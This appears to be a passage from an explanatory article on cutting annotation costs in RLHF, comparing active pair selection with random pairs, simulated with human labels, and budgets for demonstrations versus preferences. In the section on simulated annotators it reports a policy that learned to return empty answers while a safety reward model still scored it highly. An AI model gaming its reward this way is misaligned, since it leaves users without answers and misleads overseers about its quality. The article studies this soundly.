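| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

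APL also took 181 seconds per batch on an H200 GPU, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. At $3 an hour, the extra time costs about 14 cents per batch of 64 pairs, while human labels for the batch would cost $32 at 50 cents each. APL would cover the extra cost by saving one label in 200. Oh and colleagues treat the twentyfold difference in time as a strong reason not to use APL, but its win rate is the more serious problem.

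APL's one advantage was that it better preserved the model's general abilities. When Gemma 2B trained on random pairs with two of the weaker judges, some runs badly damaged those abilities, and its average benchmark score fell by 10 to 12 points. With APL, the score barely changed. That protection might justify the extra computation for a fragile model, although the effect was much smaller on stronger models.

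Oh and colleagues tested only one way of choosing pairs, which was to look for a large gap in implied reward. AERO and DeepMind's method instead use disagreement within an ensemble. Large gaps aren't always a poor guide, though. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) favours pairs with a large predicted difference in quality and reports comparable results with as little as a sixth of the labels. A developer should therefore test a selection rule against random pairs, using the intended policy and judge, before relying on a published saving.

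### What simulated annotators leave out

The human rows in the savings table are projections. Both the AERO and DeepMind studies used a reward model in place of human labelers, and nobody has shown that the same algorithms save as many labels when people provide them.

There are reasons to expect some of the saving to carry over to people. Asghari and colleagues point out that their simulator is much larger than the policies they train, so its choices are too complex for those policies to imitate easily. They hope this makes the results more likely to hold for people. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a set of tools for simulating human feedback, tested this more directly by comparing prompted language models with Mechanical Turk workers, and found high agreement. It also added random noise to the simulated labels used for training, to make them behave more like human ones. However, these labels were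 collected on responses from a single starting model. An algorithm that searches for unusual pairs might find ones on which the simulator and people agree much less.

A simulator can also give high scores to responses that no person would approve of. In one run by Oh and colleagues, a policy trained against a safety reward model gradually stopped answering. By step 500, all 16 of its sampled responses were empty, yet the reward model scored it higher than the starting policy on more than 70% of prompts. In an experiment that used one reward model for both labels and grades, this would look like a success. For AERO, Singhal and colleagues did compare the reward model with a second judge, AlpacaEval. The two ranked the four methods in broadly similar orders at every stage of training, though four methods are too few for a strong test.

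Annotators also disagree. The usual theory treats each label as a random draw from the preferences of a whole population, an assumption that *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calls idealised. A vendor's team of twenty is unlikely to resemble that population, and some members will be more careful than others, so the value of a query depends on who answers it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes methods that choose the annotator as well as the comparison, a choice that doesn't arise with a single reward model.

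Simulators don't get tired, and they take the same time over every pair. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, object that items a model finds hard are often hard for people too. If so, people will label more slowly and less reliably when an algorithm picks informative pairs for them. An example from the DeepMind study shows how this might happen. The prompt asks why a US president ordered people to hand in their gold. The least informative pair is two nearly identical sentences, while the most informative is two long answers with different reasoning, which a labeller would have to check against the article.

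The effect could also go the other way, because pairs with a real difference may produce better labels than nearly identical sentences, which are quick to read but impossible to rank reliably. Margatina and Aletras also think that simulations on existing labelled datasets may understate the benefit of choosing what to label. That argument is less reassuring for online RLHF, which generates its own responses instead of choosing them from such a dataset.

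### From fewer labels to less work

*Beyond Labels* (2026) shows how counting queries can overstate the time saved. In a word-sentiment task, a simple label took an expected 4.37 seconds. A richer query, in which the annotator also picked one of four words, took about 6.5 seconds but conveyed more information. Reaching 75% accuracy took 1,310 simple queries or 468 richer ones. The richer queries reduced the number of queries by 64% but the annotator's time by only 47%, from about 95 minutes to 51.

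A similar correction applies to chosen pairs. Suppose an algorithm needs $S$ times fewer labels in simulation, a chosen pair takes people $h$ times as long as a random one, and its label carries $q$ times as much information. The saving in wages is then roughly a factor of

$$\frac{S\,q}{h}.$$

AERO's $S$ is about 2.3. Suppose two people agree on 75% of random pairs but only 65% of the pairs the algorithm chooses. The earlier formula for noisy labels then gives $q = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. If the chosen pairs also take 50% longer to label, the saving factor is $2.3 \times 0.6/1.5$, or about 0.9, so AERO would cost slightly more than labelling random pairs. Under the same assumptions, a fivefold saving would shrink to twofold. But if the chosen pairs are clearer than random ones, with 80% agreement and no extra labelling time, AERO's saving factor would rise to about 2.8.

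These agreement rates and times are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones cheaply. The developer could mix 500 random pairs with 500 chosen ones and give each pair to two labellers, which would take 2,000 labels and cost $4,000 at $2 each. That is enough to detect a ten-point difference in agreement, and the labelling software can record the times. To check $S$ as well, the developer would have to train one policy on random pairs and another on chosen ones, with people labelling both.

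### A test with real people

One experiment compared chosen queries with random ones using human labels, though not for language models. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trained small reward models on comparisons between short clips of simulated robots. It tested five ways of measuring uncertainty on twelve tasks, with a budget of 60 queries after eight starting labels.

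With synthetic labels, three of the five methods learned significantly faster from chosen queries than from random ones. The largest gain came from an ensemble of separate networks, the closest of the five to the methods used in SEA, AERO and the DeepMind study. With crowdsourced human labels, none of the five did better with chosen queries.

Random mistakes probably don't explain the difference, because roughly 5–15% of the synthetic labels were wrong too. The researchers suggest that people in the crowd had different preferences, which a single reward function can't describe. None of the methods predicted the human labels well, even from random queries, so the test may have been too hard to show a benefit from choosing queries. It also used tiny networks and very few labels. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an ensemble that helps with simulated labels will also help with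 labels from a crowd.

More accurate reward models didn't lead to better robot policies either. Policies trained on the reward models learned from synthetic labels performed about equally well, even though some of those reward models predicted preferences clearly better than others. A method that needs fewer labels to train an accurate reward model may therefore not need fewer to train a good policy.

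### Demonstrations or preferences

A developer starting from a model trained only to predict text must also decide how much to spend on demonstrations, the example answers used for fine-tuning before RLHF. In more than 1,000 training runs, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, divided budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and preference labels on four tasks: summarising, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school maths.

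With fewer than 1,000 examples, collecting only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, putting more of the budget into preferences worked best. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially for maths. The untrained model often gave an answer without showing its working, and DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference policy discouraged it from learning to write out the steps. Making demonstrations just under 10% of the examples improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15–20%. Weakening the penalty instead helped only slightly.

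The experiments used offline DPO on models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so the best split could differ for online RLHF. Demonstrations would probably still be necessary, because if the policy never writes out its working, no method of choosing pairs can give the oracle such a response to prefer.

The relative prices of demonstrations and preference labels also matter. Using GPT-4o, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference label. They cite estimates of $0.50 to $1 per human demonstration and $0.67 per human label. They then recalculated their results for demonstrations costing between one-fifth and ten times as much as a label. In most cases, it was best to buy some demonstrations first and spend most of the remaining money on preference labels.

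Suppose a developer has $20,000, and each demonstration costs $4 and each preference label $2. If a tenth of the examples were demonstrations, the budget would buy about 900 demonstrations for $3,600 and 8,200 labels for $16,400. An algorithm that needs half as many labels has the same effect as halving their price, which strengthens the case for spending on preferences.

Raghavendra and colleagues leave computation out of the budget because it costs so little compared with annotation. They put it at $0.00001 per example, but their figures of one hour and $1.75 for 10,000 examples work out to $0.000175 per example. That is a tiny fraction of the price of a human label, but about 16% of what they paid for a GPT-4o label.

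### Which design suits which price

**When a label costs less than about a tenth of a cent**, as with a reward model or GPT-6 Luna without reasoning, a developer has little reason to ration labels. The developer can score every response and train on the best and worst, without an ensemble. The money is better spent on checking the policy with a different judge, because cheap queries make overoptimisation easy.

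When a label costs between a tenth of a cent and a few cents, whether the saved labels pay for the extra computation depends on the size of the policy and how good it needs to be. Online DPO is the simpler choice for a short run. For a longer one, the developer can run both methods for a few GPU-hours and compare their win rates at equal total cost of labels and computation.

When a label costs **around ten cents**, as with an oracle like GPT-6.2 Astra, routing with an ensemble should save more than it costs for most policies below about 50 billion parameters. The labels arrive quickly enough to update the ensemble after every batch. A fixed share of about 15% of prompts is a sensible starting point, since it did as well as AERO's automatic threshold in the one run where both were tried.

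When human labels cost from fifty cents to a few dollars each, computation is a minor expense, but waiting for labels causes major delays. The developer can afford to generate 20 responses per prompt, which adds about a tenth of a cent, but should limit the waiting by collecting labels in a few large batches of varied pairs. Including some random pairs in every batch would show whether deliberately selecting the others still helps.

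**When an expert judgement costs ten dollars or more**, making each one easier may matter as much as buying fewer. Asghari and colleagues expect comparing responses to become too hard for people as AI systems improve. They suggest that a model could explain its preference for one response and a person could check the explanation. At $400 an hour, a lawyer costs about $13 for two minutes checking a cited case, compared with $67 for ten minutes on both answers. The buyer would still need to plant errors to make sure the lawyer was checking.
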